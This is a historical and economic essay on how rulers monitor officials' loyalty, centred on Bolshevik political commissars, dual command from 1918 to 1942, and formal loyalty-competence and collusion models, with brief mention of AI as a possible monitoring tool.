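# Political commissars, rotation of officials and censorates as ways of monitoring loyalty

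## Why rulers monitor the officials they depend on

Rulers use political commissars, the rotation of officials and censorates to keep control of the people who govern and fight for them. A political commissar represents the regime beside a military commander and has equal authority. Rotation moves officials to new posts at set intervals so that they do not build a local following. Many states have combined it with a rule of avoidance, which bars officials from serving in their home area or alongside relatives. The censorate, imperial China's inspectorate, stood outside the normal chain of command, investigated officials and reported on them to the emperor. Some of these arrangements give the ruler a monitor, meaning any person, office or system whose task is to watch an official and report back, while others make monitoring less necessary. A newer question is whether AI systems could take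 over the monitoring or the officials' own work, and the answer depends on what the older arrangements were for.

In the spring of 1918 the Bolsheviks, who had seized power in Russia a few months earlier, needed an army but had almost nobody to lead it. Leon Trotsky, in effect their minister of war, recruited officers from the Tsar's old army. Many of them had no sympathy with the revolution, and he did not hide his distrust. In *Trotsky on Employment of Former Generals* (1918), he promised the generals full support if they served honestly, and added that they knew "we have eyes everywhere".

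The military-history blog Weapons and Warfare puts the number of former officers in Red service at more than 8,000 within weeks and 30,000 by the end of the year. The historian Andrei Ganin gives much better figures for the most highly trained of them, the graduates of the Tsar's General Staff academy, in *Роль специалистов Генерального штаба в победе Красной армии в Гражданской войне* (2013), an article on their part in the Red victory. Both of the Red Army's commanders-in-chief were graduates, as were 28 of the 30 chiefs of staff of fronts (groups of armies) and 11 of the 21 front commanders. In individual armies, graduates made up 105 of 148 chiefs of staff but only 43 of 106 commanders. Ganin explains the gap partly by the academy's training, which prepared men for staff work, and partly by the Bolsheviks' concern about the loyalty of commanders. Party men held almost all the political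 posts above them.

The concern was reasonable. By Ganin's estimate, almost one in three of the academy's graduates defected from the Red Army to its enemies between 1918 and 1920, and several dozen others worked for the enemy while keeping their Red Army posts. In the summer of 1918, almost everyone at the academy defected.

A ruler faces a loyalty-competence tradeoff when the officials best able to do the work are also the ones best able to betray him. A staff officer with the skill to plan an offensive could also sabotage one, and the Whites, the anti-Bolshevik armies, wanted his skills as much as the Reds did. The economist Konstantin Sonin, with Georgy Egorov, built what the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first formal model of the tradeoff. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, in The Moscow Times, Sonin adds that able subordinates change sides sooner because they notice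 a leader's weakness sooner.

The Bolsheviks lost whole regiments when they relied on loyal men instead of the old officers. Trotsky (1918), in *The Military Specialists and the Red Army*, described units lost because the commander posted no sentries, misunderstood an order or could not read a map. He wrote that it was hard to say whether betrayal by the old officers or the incompetence of many new ones had done more harm. He had every reason to play down betrayal, because he was defending the officers' recruitment against critics in his own party, but "hard to say" is probably a fair report of what he knew. He usually answered these critics by asking them to find him ten divisional commanders, fifty regimental commanders, two army commanders and a front commander, all Communists, and by his account they laughed and changed the subject.

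### What the ruler cannot see

Economists and political scientists treat the Bolsheviks' difficulty as a case of the principal-agent problem. LibreTexts' *Principal Agent Problems* defines this problem as arising when one person, the principal, asks another person with different motivations, the agent, to do something. Here the ruler is the principal and the official is the agent. Their different motivations matter mainly because the ruler cannot see everything the official does. Complete monitoring is either infeasible or too expensive, according to Magazinnik (2020) in *The Bureaucracy*, a lecture for an MIT course on American politics. The official therefore knows things that the ruler does not. He can also act badly without the ruler finding out, a problem called moral hazard.

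Tarasov, in *Andrei Ganin, Kadry General´nogo shtaba v period Grazhdanskoi voiny v Rossii 1917–1922*, a review of Ganin's two-volume study of 2023, reports that conviction moved only a minority of the former officers on either side. Most kept soldiering because it was their profession, they wanted a career, they had families to feed, or they hoped a uniform would protect them from arrest. Ioakim Vatsetis, the first Red commander-in-chief and a former officer himself, reported that others saw the specialists as a necessary evil, to be thrown overboard afterwards like a squeezed lemon. The officers did not expect gratitude, which gave them some reason to keep their options open.

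Some Communists proposed to deal with the gap in knowledge by changing the titles, so that a Communist soldier would command the division and the specialist would merely advise him. Trotsky answered that a treacherous adviser would pass off his plan on a commander who could not judge it, and would run less risk than before because the commander would answer for the result. If the Communist was capable of seeing through the trick, he could have done so as a commissar. Outside armies too, authority over an expert does not give a ruler the expert's knowledge. A monitor can help only if he knows the trade himself or looks for signs that an outsider can read, such as missing money or a wife and children who have quietly left town.

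### Betrayal, capture and graft

Rulers have used monitors and postings against three dangers. The gravest is betrayal to a rival. In *To the Commissars and the Military Specialists*, Trotsky (1918) named four officers who had volunteered for Red service and then defected to foreign forces, among them Muravyov, who had commanded a front. The rival may also be the official himself. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which the agent can attempt a coup to become the principal.

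Whether officials betray a ruler depends a good deal on how strong he looks. Trotsky pointed out that the Tsar's generals had abandoned the Tsar once he was in difficulties, and expected them to abandon the Bolsheviks far more readily if the Bolsheviks began to lose. *С кем был Генеральный штаб во время Гражданской войны в России* (Ganin, 2017), a statistical study of which side these officers served, partly supports him. It found 695 academy-trained officers on the Red Army's books in October 1918. A year later, when the White general Denikin was advancing on Moscow, the Reds had 586, while the White armies in the south had gone from 343 to 819. By October 1920 the Whites were close to defeat and the Red figure had risen to 768. These shifts were not all calculated, since officers tended to serve whoever held the place where they lived, and the Reds usually enrolled the White staff officers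 they captured. Even so, a ruler should expect most desertions when he most needs his officials.

Capture by local interests is slower and may involve no crime. An official lives among the people he governs, does business with them, perhaps marries into one of their families, and comes to see the central government's demands from their side. Trotsky wrote admiringly of a captain who felt so close to his men that he refused any post above the command of a section. Such attachment is a virtue in a captain, but in a provincial governor or an army commander it can give a region or an army a patron with the means to defy the ruler.

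An official may also be corrupt or idle, taking bribes, padding his accounts or doing as little as he can. Writers on governance usually have this danger in mind when they speak of principals and agents. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) describes the usual remedies, which are to bring the agent's interests closer to the principal's, or to watch his performance and reward or punish him for it.

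A monitor who is good at catching one kind of offender may be useless against another. Embezzlement tends to recur and leaves traces in the accounts. Treason may happen only once, and the first sign of it may be that the official has fled. Capture often involves no offence, so there is no evidence of one to find. The Bolsheviks nevertheless asked their commissars to deal with all three problems. Trotsky (1918), in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*, a decree of April that year, charged them with preventing conspiracy, keeping the army from growing apart from the Soviet state, and checking on spending and diligence.

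### Loyalty, honesty and obedience to law

An official can be loyal without being honest. In his 2017 study, Ganin writes that at least 54 percent of the academy-trained officers who served at some point in the Red Army served the new government "honestly", by the formal criterion that they served in no other army. This criterion is a rough measure of one kind of loyalty. An officer who sold his regiment's boots but never changed sides would meet it. So, it seems, would a White agent who stayed in his Red Army post until the end of the war. An officer whom the Reds captured from the Whites in 1919, and who then served them faithfully, would not.

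A loyal official does not help the ruler's rivals or weaken the ruler's hold on power. An honest one does not steal, take bribes or falsify reports. A law-abiding one obeys the law, even when the ruler would prefer him to break it. An official may have any one of these qualities without the others.

Trotsky (1918), in *The Officer Question*, drew part of this distinction when he sorted the old officers into groups. Some were unscrupulous men with tarnished reputations who had hastily declared themselves Bolsheviks. A small and valuable group worked tirelessly for the new army, and he thought it absurd to require them to declare themselves Bolsheviks too. A monitor who judged officers by their professions of loyalty would therefore have promoted the wrong men.

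Loyalty can conflict with the law in more brutal ways. On 30 September 1918 Trotsky (1918), in *Holding Families of Officers Hostage*, ordered army headquarters and district commissars to send in lists of officers who had defected, with details of their families, so that the authorities could arrest the relatives. He did not accuse the relatives of any offence. A commissar who refused to compile his list, on the principle that nobody should answer for a brother's treason, would have been closer to what most legal codes require, but the regime would have trusted him less than a loyal monitor who compiled it promptly.

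Monitoring can therefore protect one of these qualities and damage another. A police chief who cares only about loyalty may leave a thieving governor in office, because evidence of the theft gives the ruler a hold over the governor. An honest auditor may bring down the ruler's most dependable ally. When historians judge that an inspectorate succeeded, it matters whether they mean that the ruler stayed in power, that the treasury lost less money, or that the inspectors held officials to the law.

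### What else a ruler can do

A ruler who distrusts his officials has alternatives to watching them. He can appoint relatives or mediocrities, who have less to offer a rival, and accept worse work. He can pay officials more, so that they have something to lose. Trotsky recalled that socialist writers had always expected to win over some specialists with high salaries. He can take hostages, as under the order of September 1918. He can also purge the officials he suspects, but *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* suggests, using a model of "degenerate autocracy", that repression raises the stakes for a dictator and pushes him further towards choosing loyalty over competence.

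The Bolsheviks combined threats with supervision. Ganin judges that fear of punishment made the specialists work more responsibly, but that frequent and mostly groundless arrests also made them passive and encouraged betrayal. The Bolsheviks arrested one former general, S. M. Yazykov, then released him and gave him a post while the investigation continued. He fled to the Whites in the summer of 1919, before it ended.

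Supervision also caused problems. Trotsky complained to the commissars that some of them treated honourable men as traitors, and that others tried to take over command and operations, which blurred responsibility. Trotsky (1918), in *About the Ex-Officers*, warned that wholesale attacks on the specialists were causing "uncertainty and dismay" among commanders, and that former officers in civilian jobs had become afraid of being transferred to the army. Ganin still judges the commissars' supervision favourably, partly because the Reds won. That is weak evidence on its own, since by his own account they also had far more soldiers.

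What monitoring offers in return is the chance to employ people whom the ruler would otherwise have to leave out. It does not make a poor officer a good one. It may make a good officer safe enough to use. Four devices recur in the history of such attempts:

| Device | How it works | What it observes or prevents | Danger it mainly meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared command | A commissar serves beside the commander, and important orders need the agreement of both | Observes orders and dispatches as they pass; can stop an order that looks treasonous | Betrayal to a rival |
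| Rotation | Officials move to new posts at set intervals | Prevents an official from building a local following | Capture by local interests; also betrayal, since a rebel needs a base |
| Rule of avoidance | Officials may not serve in their home area or alongside relatives | Prevents an official from holding power over, or together with, his own kin | Capture by local interests; also graft that favours relatives |
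| Inspection | An office outside the chain of command investigates officials and reports upward | Observes accounts, conduct and complaints, often after the event | Graft or idleness; sometimes betrayal |

Shared command and inspection produce information, so they depend on a monitor who can interpret what he sees and is willing to report it. A commissar who cannot read a map may countersign a disastrous order in good faith. Rotation and avoidance require much less of the ruler. Even if he has no idea what a governor is doing, he can transfer the governor after a few years or decline to send him to the county where his brothers own the land.

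## How monitoring changes the choice between an able and a loyal official

An able official is safer to employ if a monitor raises the price that a rival must pay for the official's treason. Egorov and Sonin's model of the loyalty-competence tradeoff in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) has no monitor, but it gives a formula for this price, and a monitor is easy to add.

The model has a ruler, a vizier who advises him, and an enemy who wants to overthrow him. The enemy is strong with probability q and otherwise weak. The ruler cannot tell which, but the vizier receives a signal. A strong enemy always sets off a warning, and a weak one sets off a false warning with probability 1 − θ, where θ, between 0 and 1, is the vizier's competence. A vizier with θ = 1 never mistakes a weak enemy for a strong one, while a vizier with θ = 0 gets a warning every time and so learns nothing.

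The enemy then offers the vizier a bribe to betray the ruler. If the vizier refuses, he collects his pay, w. If he accepts and the enemy is strong, the ruler falls and the vizier collects the bribe. If he accepts and the enemy turns out to be weak, the ruler survives, discovers the betrayal and pays him nothing.

A vizier who has had no warning knows that the enemy is weak, so he refuses any bribe. One who has had a warning must work out how likely it is to be true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the enemy really is strong is

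p = q / (q + (1 − θ)(1 − q)).

A bribe of size B is then worth pB to him on average, and he refuses it if pB is no more than w. The largest bribe he refuses, L, is therefore w divided by p, which comes to

L = w + (1 − θ)((1 − q)/q)w.

As θ rises, the second term shrinks and L falls towards w. Suppose w = 1 and q = 0.5. An able vizier (θ = 0.9) who gets a warning is 91 percent sure that the enemy is strong, and the enemy can buy him for anything above 1.1. A mediocre one (θ = 0.2) is only 56 percent sure, so the enemy must offer him more than 1.8. The mediocre vizier demands more because he is more afraid of joining the losing side, not because he is more principled or better paid.

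Egorov and Sonin also find that weak and vulnerable rulers give up more competence when choosing a vizier than secure rulers do. The numbers above are not estimates. In The Moscow Times, Sonin called the 2011 model a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

### Adding a monitor

The following illustration is not in Egorov and Sonin's paper. Suppose that a monitor exposes a plot with probability m before the enemy can strike, and that an exposed vizier gets nothing. The vizier collects the bribe only if the enemy is strong and the monitor misses the plot, so the bribe has to rise to L/(1 − m). At m = 0.39, the bribe needed to turn the able vizier rises from 1.1 to 1.8, the same as for a mediocre vizier who is not monitored. Anything that makes detection cheaper, including AI, works by raising m.

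| Vizier | Chance that the enemy is strong (q) | Vizier's confidence after a warning | Price when unwatched | Price with a monitor (m = 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able (θ = 0.9) | 0.5 | 91% | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Mediocre (θ = 0.2) | 0.5 | 56% | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| Able (θ = 0.9) | 0.9 | 99% | 1.01 | 1.66 |
| Mediocre (θ = 0.2) | 0.9 | 92% | 1.09 | 1.79 |

A ruler needs a vizier whom the enemy cannot afford to buy, even if a more loyal one is available. A monitor raises the prices of able and mediocre viziers by the same proportion, so the able vizier is still no more loyal than a mediocre one under the same supervision. But monitoring can raise his price beyond what the enemy can pay. If the enemy can raise 1.7, he can buy the able vizier when nobody watches him, but he cannot buy the watched able vizier or the mediocre one. The ruler may as well employ the able man and have him watched.

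He could get the same effect by raising the able vizier's pay from 1 to about 1.64. A monitor is the better bargain if he costs less than the difference. Threats are a much poorer substitute. The 2023 version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, Egorov and Sonin's later paper, has a formula of the same form with a punishment, π, for a vizier whom the surviving ruler catches:

L = w + (1 − θ)((1 − q)/q)(w + π).

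With the numbers above, the punishment would have to be worth seven times the able vizier's pay to raise his price to 1.8. No punishment is large enough to deter a perfectly informed vizier, because he betrays only rulers who are about to fall and will not be around to punish him. A monitor can catch him beforehand, while the ruler is still able to punish him. If m = 0.39 and the punishment is worth one year's pay, the price of even a perfectly informed vizier rises to about 2.3, from 1 without a monitor. Supervision and punishment therefore work much better together than either does alone, at least against able officials.

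The 2026 version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* has no monitor either, but it briefly considers a similar case, in which a ruler has two lieutenants and each gains from treason only if the other commits it too. Each must allow for the chance that the other has missed the ruler's weakness or will stay loyal, and this chance affects his calculation in the same way as m. Egorov and Sonin find that, at every level of competence, the bribe needed is higher than with a single lieutenant, so the ruler can risk appointing abler men. A ruler may therefore get some of the benefit of a monitor by dividing a job between two people who cannot be sure of each other.

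The monitor must also be accurate. Suppose he denounces a loyal vizier with probability f and the ruler believes him. Loyalty is then worth only (1 − f)w, and the price of treason falls to (1 − f)L/(1 − m). With m at 0.39 and f at 0.2, the able vizier's price is 1.44, so false accusations cancel about half of the monitor's effect. If f equals m, the monitor's accusations are no better than random, and the price returns to 1.1. This fits Ganin's judgement that groundless arrests pushed the Tsar's former officers towards betrayal.

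The two lower rows of the table suggest when a ruler would want a monitor. When the enemy is very likely to be strong, even a mediocre vizier can be fairly confident of a warning, and his price is only 8 percent above the able man's, so choosing him adds little loyalty. A monitor still raises the price by the same proportion as before. By this reasoning, a ruler in serious danger should hire able people and watch them, as the Bolsheviks did in 1918. This is in tension with the finding that vulnerable rulers choose less competent viziers. The 2023 version of the later paper repeated that finding, but the corresponding result in the 2026 version mentions only the ruler's stakes and the cost of precautions, so the point is perhaps less settled than the rest of the theory.

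### Interference with the work

Besides drawing a salary, a monitor gets in the official's way. A commander who must explain each order to a second man loses time, and a frightened one avoids any decision that might look suspicious if it went wrong. Trotsky complained that some commissars tried to run operations themselves, which is worse because the ruler has hired an expert and then let an amateur overrule him. If monitoring reduces an able official's performance to what a mediocre one would have achieved, the ruler has gained nothing by hiring the better man.

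Interference can also undo some of the loyalty that supervision creates. Officials who fail to carry out the ruler's policies weaken him, which raises q. In the example, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the mediocre vizier's price from 1.8 to 1.53. The able vizier's price hardly changes because it was already close to his pay.

Other methods of control have a similar drawback. Egorov and Sonin contrast their theory with a 2015 model by R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, in which the ruler appoints the most competent general he can find and controls him by underfunding him. The general is then too weak to seize power, but he is also weaker against the enemy.

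### When the monitor can be bought

The other drawback of monitoring is collusion, in which the monitor hides what he knows in return for a share of the gain. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, revised version published 1986) analyses collusion in a hierarchy made up of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent's output depends on his effort and on conditions that may be good or bad. The principal sees only the output, so an agent in good conditions can work less, produce what a hard-working agent would have produced in bad conditions, and blame the conditions. A governor who reports a poor harvest in a good year is doing much the same.

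In Tirole's model, the supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions the agent faces and sometimes finds nothing. He can hide proof but cannot forge it. If he finds proof that conditions are good, the agent stands to lose his easy life and will pay the supervisor to report that he found nothing. The principal foresees this and can reward the supervisor for proof by at least as much as the agent would pay him to hide it. Or he can change the agent's contract so that the agent gains less from concealment, which usually means accepting less output. The supervisor is still worth employing, though collusion reduces his value to the principal.

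The reward a ruler must offer a monitor for reporting treason can be large. If the able vizier accepts a bribe of 1.9 and the monitor finds proof but keeps quiet, the vizier can expect to gain about 1.73, so he would promise the monitor up to that amount for his silence. The ruler has to offer more than 1.73 for a single report, which is well over the vizier's whole pay. Harsher punishment makes the problem worse, because a vizier who also faced a penalty worth 1 would promise up to 2.64. If half of all monitors sold their silence, the effective value of m would fall from 0.39 to about 0.2, and the able vizier's price would fall from 1.8 to 1.37.

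How much collusion harms the ruler depends on the kind of evidence. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed that it does no additional harm if the supervisor monitors the agent's effort and his report is "hard" information, meaning that he can conceal evidence but not invent it. Missing grain is fairly hard evidence, while a general's tone of voice is soft. When a monitor deals in soft evidence, a reward big enough to outbid a traitor's bribe is also big enough to make him accuse loyal officials, which raises f.

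An official can also pay the monitor not to look for evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover such payments. They found that the principal can ignore them if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. The danger seems greater where supervision is laborious. Such payments also leave less trace than hiding evidence does, because a monitor who stopped opening letters years ago may never have learned anything he could confess.

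Some monitors keep quiet out of fear. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, modelled an agent who threatens to retaliate against a monitor who reports him. If the principal acts on every complaint and only on complaints, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor has reported him. The principal does better if he sometimes ignores a complaint and sometimes investigates without one, so that the agent can't be sure whether the monitor complained. But he then lets some guilty officials escape and investigates some innocent ones.

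### Who monitors the monitor

A ruler can appoint a second monitor to watch the first, but then someone has to watch the second. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested arranging the monitoring in a circle, so that B monitors A, C monitors how B does his job, and A monitors how C does his. Everyone is then watched, but A has power over C, who checks A's own monitor, and the three have ample opportunity to collude.

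*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that gives the monitor a reason to do his job even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what he saw. The principal occasionally asks the agent, in secret, to misbehave, and rewards the monitor for reporting it. A monitor who does not look will miss these planted offences and lose the reward. Because the offences can be rare, the agent behaves properly nearly all the time, which Rahman calls virtual enforcement. A ruler could test a commissar this way by having a general leave a compromising letter on his own desk. The method works better against lazy monitors than corrupt ones, because the general could warn the commissar and split the reward with him.

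Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, assumed that guardians have no ethical motives, that each watches the next along a chain, and that any two neighbours can strike a bargain to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. Under these assumptions, monitoring fails altogether if rewards and punishments are limited in size. The assumptions are severe, but the result implies that a working system of supervision needs something besides rewards and punishments, such as people who believe in the regime, or neighbours in the chain who cannot make a deal because they dislike or hardly know each other.

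A monitor needs both competence and loyalty, so a ruler faces the same tradeoff in choosing a monitor as in choosing an official. A commissar who understands a campaign well enough to spot sabotage can also tell whether the regime is losing the war, which makes him easier to turn against the ruler. Monitoring may still work because even a non-expert can recognize some signs of treason. A ruler may therefore be able to pair a loyal but mediocre commissar with an able commander and get useful work from both.

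The same numbers give a rough idea of what this is worth. Suppose that the monitor is as competent as the mediocre vizier and is paid the same, and that the two men's mistakes are independent. An enemy who wants to be certain that nobody reports the plot must bribe both, for 1.1 and 1.8, or 2.9 in all. But if the two men share their warnings, two warnings are more convincing than one, so each man's price falls to 1.08 and the total to 2.16. A ruler therefore has good reason to prefer that his general and his commissar not become friends, even if neither has yet done anything wrong.

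### What the later models imply

The later models don't include monitors either, so any prediction about when rulers will use monitors must be inferred. From the 2011 model, one can infer that rulers will monitor when skill greatly affects the outcome and a rival can offer the official more than the ruler pays, as in a war against a well-funded enemy.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* argues that a repressive ruler prefers loyal officials because, having executed his opponents, he can expect the same treatment if he falls. The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner of a power struggle represses the loser. Under some conditions it also has a gentler one, in which losers survive and may return to office. Egorov and Sonin mention nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once. Their example of the harsher path is Vladimir Putin, who gave high-level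 government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

The model separates two ways in which the ruler can lose power. The lieutenant may see the danger and lie about it, or he may honestly fail to see it. In the 2026 version, the combined probability is

qθ(1 − F) + q(1 − θ),

where F is the chance that a lieutenant who has seen the danger stays loyal. A monitor can reduce only the first part. The second depends on competence alone: with q at 0.5 it is 5 percent for a lieutenant who reads the situation correctly nine times in ten, and 20 percent for one who does so six times in ten. Repressive rulers should therefore want monitors more than others do, because treason would cost them more and because supervision would let them employ people who make fewer honest mistakes. A ruler who spends the extra security on still more loyal mediocrities will go on making bad decisions, with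 a monitor on the payroll.

In both of these models the threat comes from an outside enemy. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, by Gehlbach and his co-authors, it comes from an agent inside the palace who can attempt a coup. An agent who succeeds then faces the same problem with an agent of his own, and a ruler may decide to have no agent at all. According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's conference session *Models of Autocracy* (2026), competent agents are dangerous because they are more likely to succeed in a coup and have more to gain from one, since they would be better at preventing the next.

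The model produces three kinds of regime, and Gehlbach names each after a historical figure. Rulers who are incompetent, or whose office is very lucrative, tend to rule alone, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. In eight years he had no regular right-hand man, and he often served as his own minister of defence. Most rulers who do take an agent choose someone of moderate ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A highly competent ruler can risk a highly competent deputy. Kemal Atatürk, for example, governed Turkey for most of fifteen years with İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president.

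If a monitor made coups less likely to succeed, rulers like Amin, who otherwise forgo help altogether, would gain the most. But they may also be the least able to use a monitor, because someone has to judge his reports, and a monitor who knows everyone's secrets could attempt a coup himself. Atatürk would have needed a monitor less, although nothing in the model suggests he would have been better off without one.

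The outside-enemy models leave out a difficulty raised in an earlier account of the project, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo 2025). No court or other third party enforces a dictator's promises to his agent. An agent who is cheated cannot safely resign, since the dictator may treat resignation as betrayal and imprison or kill him. The dictator keeps his promises because the agent could attempt a coup. A monitor good enough to prevent every coup would remove that protection, and an able person who understood this might ask for much more pay or decline the job. Such a ruler may want enough supervision to make a coup risky, but not so much that nobody able will work for him.

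## Political commissars and dual command in the Soviet army

The decree on commissars that Trotsky signed in April 1918 required at least one commissar to sign each order from a military council, the board in charge of a large force, alongside the commanders for the order to be valid. This sharing of authority is called dual command. Under one-man command, the alternative, the commander alone decides and any political officer is his subordinate. Between 1918 and 1942 the Soviet leadership gave up dual command three times and brought it back twice.

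### One order, two signatures

Suppose a former Tsarist colonel, now commanding a Red division, wants to pull two regiments back behind a river. His commissar has read the same reports and dispatches, because the decree entitles him to receive them. The colonel drafts the order in the commissar's presence, and the military decision is mainly the colonel's responsibility. The commissar then countersigns, vouching only that the colonel's reasons for the order were military, not counterrevolutionary. If the withdrawal turns into a rout, only the colonel is held responsible.

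Once a commissar had signed an order, it had the force of law, and he had to make sure the troops obeyed it to the letter. If he knowingly let them disobey, he faced dismissal and prosecution. His signature also helped the former Tsarist officer who commanded them, because soldiers who had little reason to trust such an officer were probably more willing to obey him when a revolutionary had endorsed the order.

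A commissar who thought a colonel's order to withdraw was unwise could not stop it, and instead reported his dissatisfaction to the military council above. He could countermand the order only if he had grounds to believe that the colonel's motives were counterrevolutionary. In principle, this rule kept amateurs from overruling experts on military matters, but it depended on the commissar's judgment of the colonel's motives. A traitor's retreat could look exactly like a prudent one, and a commissar who mistook a traitor for a loyal officer would have his own name on the traitor's order. He therefore had some reason to be too suspicious.

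Trotsky divided the work more finely in an article now in the Marxists Internet Archive. The commissar had the fewest rights in operations, because a battle cannot have two commanders, but he could offer advice and check that the troops carried out orders. The two men had almost the same rights in organisation, administration and supply, which they mostly handled in the rear before any fighting. The commissar led in political education. They were to refer minor disagreements to their superiors for arbitration. If they repeatedly disagreed over essentials, their superiors would have to remove whichever of them was in the wrong. Neither could be sure that he would be the one to stay, so both had a reason to settle disagreements privately, and that habit would make it easier for them to collude.

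Trotsky had little patience with what he called the "grumbler-commissar", who arrived in a regiment determined to impose stricter control before he knew how anything worked, met resistance, and ended up complaining about everyone. Trotsky thought such men were a small minority. He believed commissars already had enough power and needed to learn to use it without disrupting other people's work.

The commander could not easily punish a commissar for an unfavourable report. The decree made the commissar's person inviolable and treated interference with his duties as a very serious crime against the state. The commissar could turn to the superior military council or to a central Bureau of Military Commissars, which coordinated the commissars' work, sent them instructions and answered their requests.

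### Party cells and special departments

Trotsky wrote that commissars could do their work fully only if a cell of Communist soldiers in every unit supported them. Cell members lived among the troops and would have heard things that a commissar at headquarters did not. In principle, they had the same rights as other soldiers and far more duties, but Trotsky worried that unreliable men would join in search of privileges. He also wanted the army's political departments, which worked under the party's Central Committee, to keep removing careerists from among the commissars.

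The secret police, then called the Cheka, watched the army separately from the commissars. *Army subversion in the Civil War and the 1920s* (2016), a blog article based on historical scholarship, describes how the Cheka set up special departments to look for counterrevolution in the ranks, soon after betrayals such as Muravyov's mutiny of July 1918. The Cheka was especially afraid that Whites were posing as military specialists. Its head, Feliks Dzerzhinsky, reported in 1919 that some had obtained command positions in the Red Army, which, if true, means the commissars had failed to stop them.

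A commander who had won over his commissar still had to worry about the party cell and the special department, which answered to different superiors. These separate channels made collusion harder, because a plotter had to deceive or bribe people in each one. They also meant that more people might mistake an unusual but sensible order for treason.

### A temporary arrangement

In July 1918 Trotsky defended the use of Tsarist officers at the Fifth Congress of Soviets, before it voted on the *Soviet Resolution on Military Matters* (1918). He argued that the army had to use them, just as it had to use the Tsar's guns and armoured cars. He accepted that they might turn traitor, but said the same danger existed on the railways and in the banks, where the government also relied on the old specialists. The government could only keep strict control over them. He expected to have many working-class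 officers within a year. The delegates resolved to train new officers and to punish treacherous specialists with death.

Commissars were therefore meant to fill the gap until the regime had its own experts. A 1919 text on the army's internal regulations, also in the Marxists Internet Archive, describes dual command as transitional and reports that commissars were learning to command units. In an order to commanders and commissars, included in the Revolutionary War Council of the Republic's *The Red Army on a Peace Footing* (1923), Trotsky explained that command had been divided because "the revolutionaries did not know the soldier's trade". He expected one person increasingly to hold both posts.

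The leadership gave commissars military training and brought commanders into the party. According to *The Soviet Armed Forces* (Tyushkevich 1978), an official Soviet history, former commissars and other political workers made up about a quarter of the students and graduates of military schools in 1924–25, and they usually went on to command. By the end of 1925, more than 40 percent of commanders belonged to the party.

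On 2 March 1925 the Revolutionary Military Council, which ran the armed forces, ordered the change to one-man command in two forms. A commander who was a party member could take over all the commissar's functions, with a political officer to assist him. Other commanders controlled combat training, administration and supply, while a commissar directed political work and shared responsibility for the unit's readiness to fight. A new statute in November 1928 left commissars responsible only for political work and morale. *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981), a study for the US Army Russian Institute, dates the end of general countersigning to the 1925 reform and finds that every unit had one-man command by 1931.

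One-man command spread fastest among senior commanders. According to Tyushkevich, 84 percent of corps commanders had it in 1928, compared with 74 percent of division commanders, 48 percent of regimental commanders and 42 percent of commanders of smaller units. Party membership explains only part of this pattern. In 1926, 85 percent of corps commanders were party members, but only 55 percent of division commanders were, hardly more than the 52 percent among company commanders. Yet division commanders were much more likely than company commanders to have one-man command two years later, perhaps because the party knew its senior men better.

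For a while, the Bolsheviks avoided the tradeoff between loyalty and competence without posting a monitor at every headquarters. They trained loyal people until they were competent and admitted competent people to the party. This took about seven years from the first decree, and it worked only as long as the leadership believed that party membership was evidence of loyalty.

### Back and forth, 1937–1942

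In May 1937 the leadership restored commissars by a decree that also created military councils for the military districts. The decree appears in the Council of People's Commissars' *Collection of laws and regulations of the Workers' and Peasants' Government* (1937) for 25 May. Tyushkevich calls their return a temporary measure, which the army needed because of its re-equipment with modern weapons and the wish for stronger party leadership. He adds that it did not mean giving up the principle of one-man command.

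His explanation leaves out the purge. Whitewood's thesis *The Red Army and the Terror* puts the number of army leaders discharged, arrested or executed in 1937–38 at 35,000 or more. Those shot on Stalin's orders included Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a former Tsarist officer who had proved his loyalty in the Civil War. According to Connolly, the commissars of these years screened officers for political complacency. They were formally the commanders' equals but in practice more powerful. A 1939 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quotes the army's own paper as calling the commissar "the chief power in the Red Army". Many commissars were also purged, despite their power.

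The later switches came quickly:

| Date | Change | Reason given in the decree | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 1940 | Deputies for political affairs replace commissars | Commissars have fulfilled their basic tasks, and commanders have grown stronger | Five months after the costly war with Finland |
| 16 July 1941 | Commissars return to regiments, divisions and staffs | War has widened political work and made commanders' work harder | Less than four weeks after the German invasion |
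| 9 October 1942 | Deputies replace commissars for good | Commanders have proved their devotion, and commissars may hold the army back | The battle of Stalingrad |

The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the standing body of the Soviet legislature, issued all three decrees. *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) abolished the commissars' statute of 15 August 1937 and made the commander fully responsible for his unit, including its political work. The Presidium reversed this decision eleven months later.

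In 1918, as Trotsky described the job, the commissar vouched for the commander's motives and bore no responsibility for the outcome of a battle. When commissars returned in 1941, the statute in the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) made them responsible "equally with the commander" for the unit's military tasks. They were to strengthen the commander's authority if he deserved it, and to exercise "rigid control" over the fulfilment of orders from above. A monitor who will be blamed for a defeat has more reason to interfere in planning the battle. He also has a reason, which the commissar of 1918 lacked, to help the commander hide a failure from their superiors.

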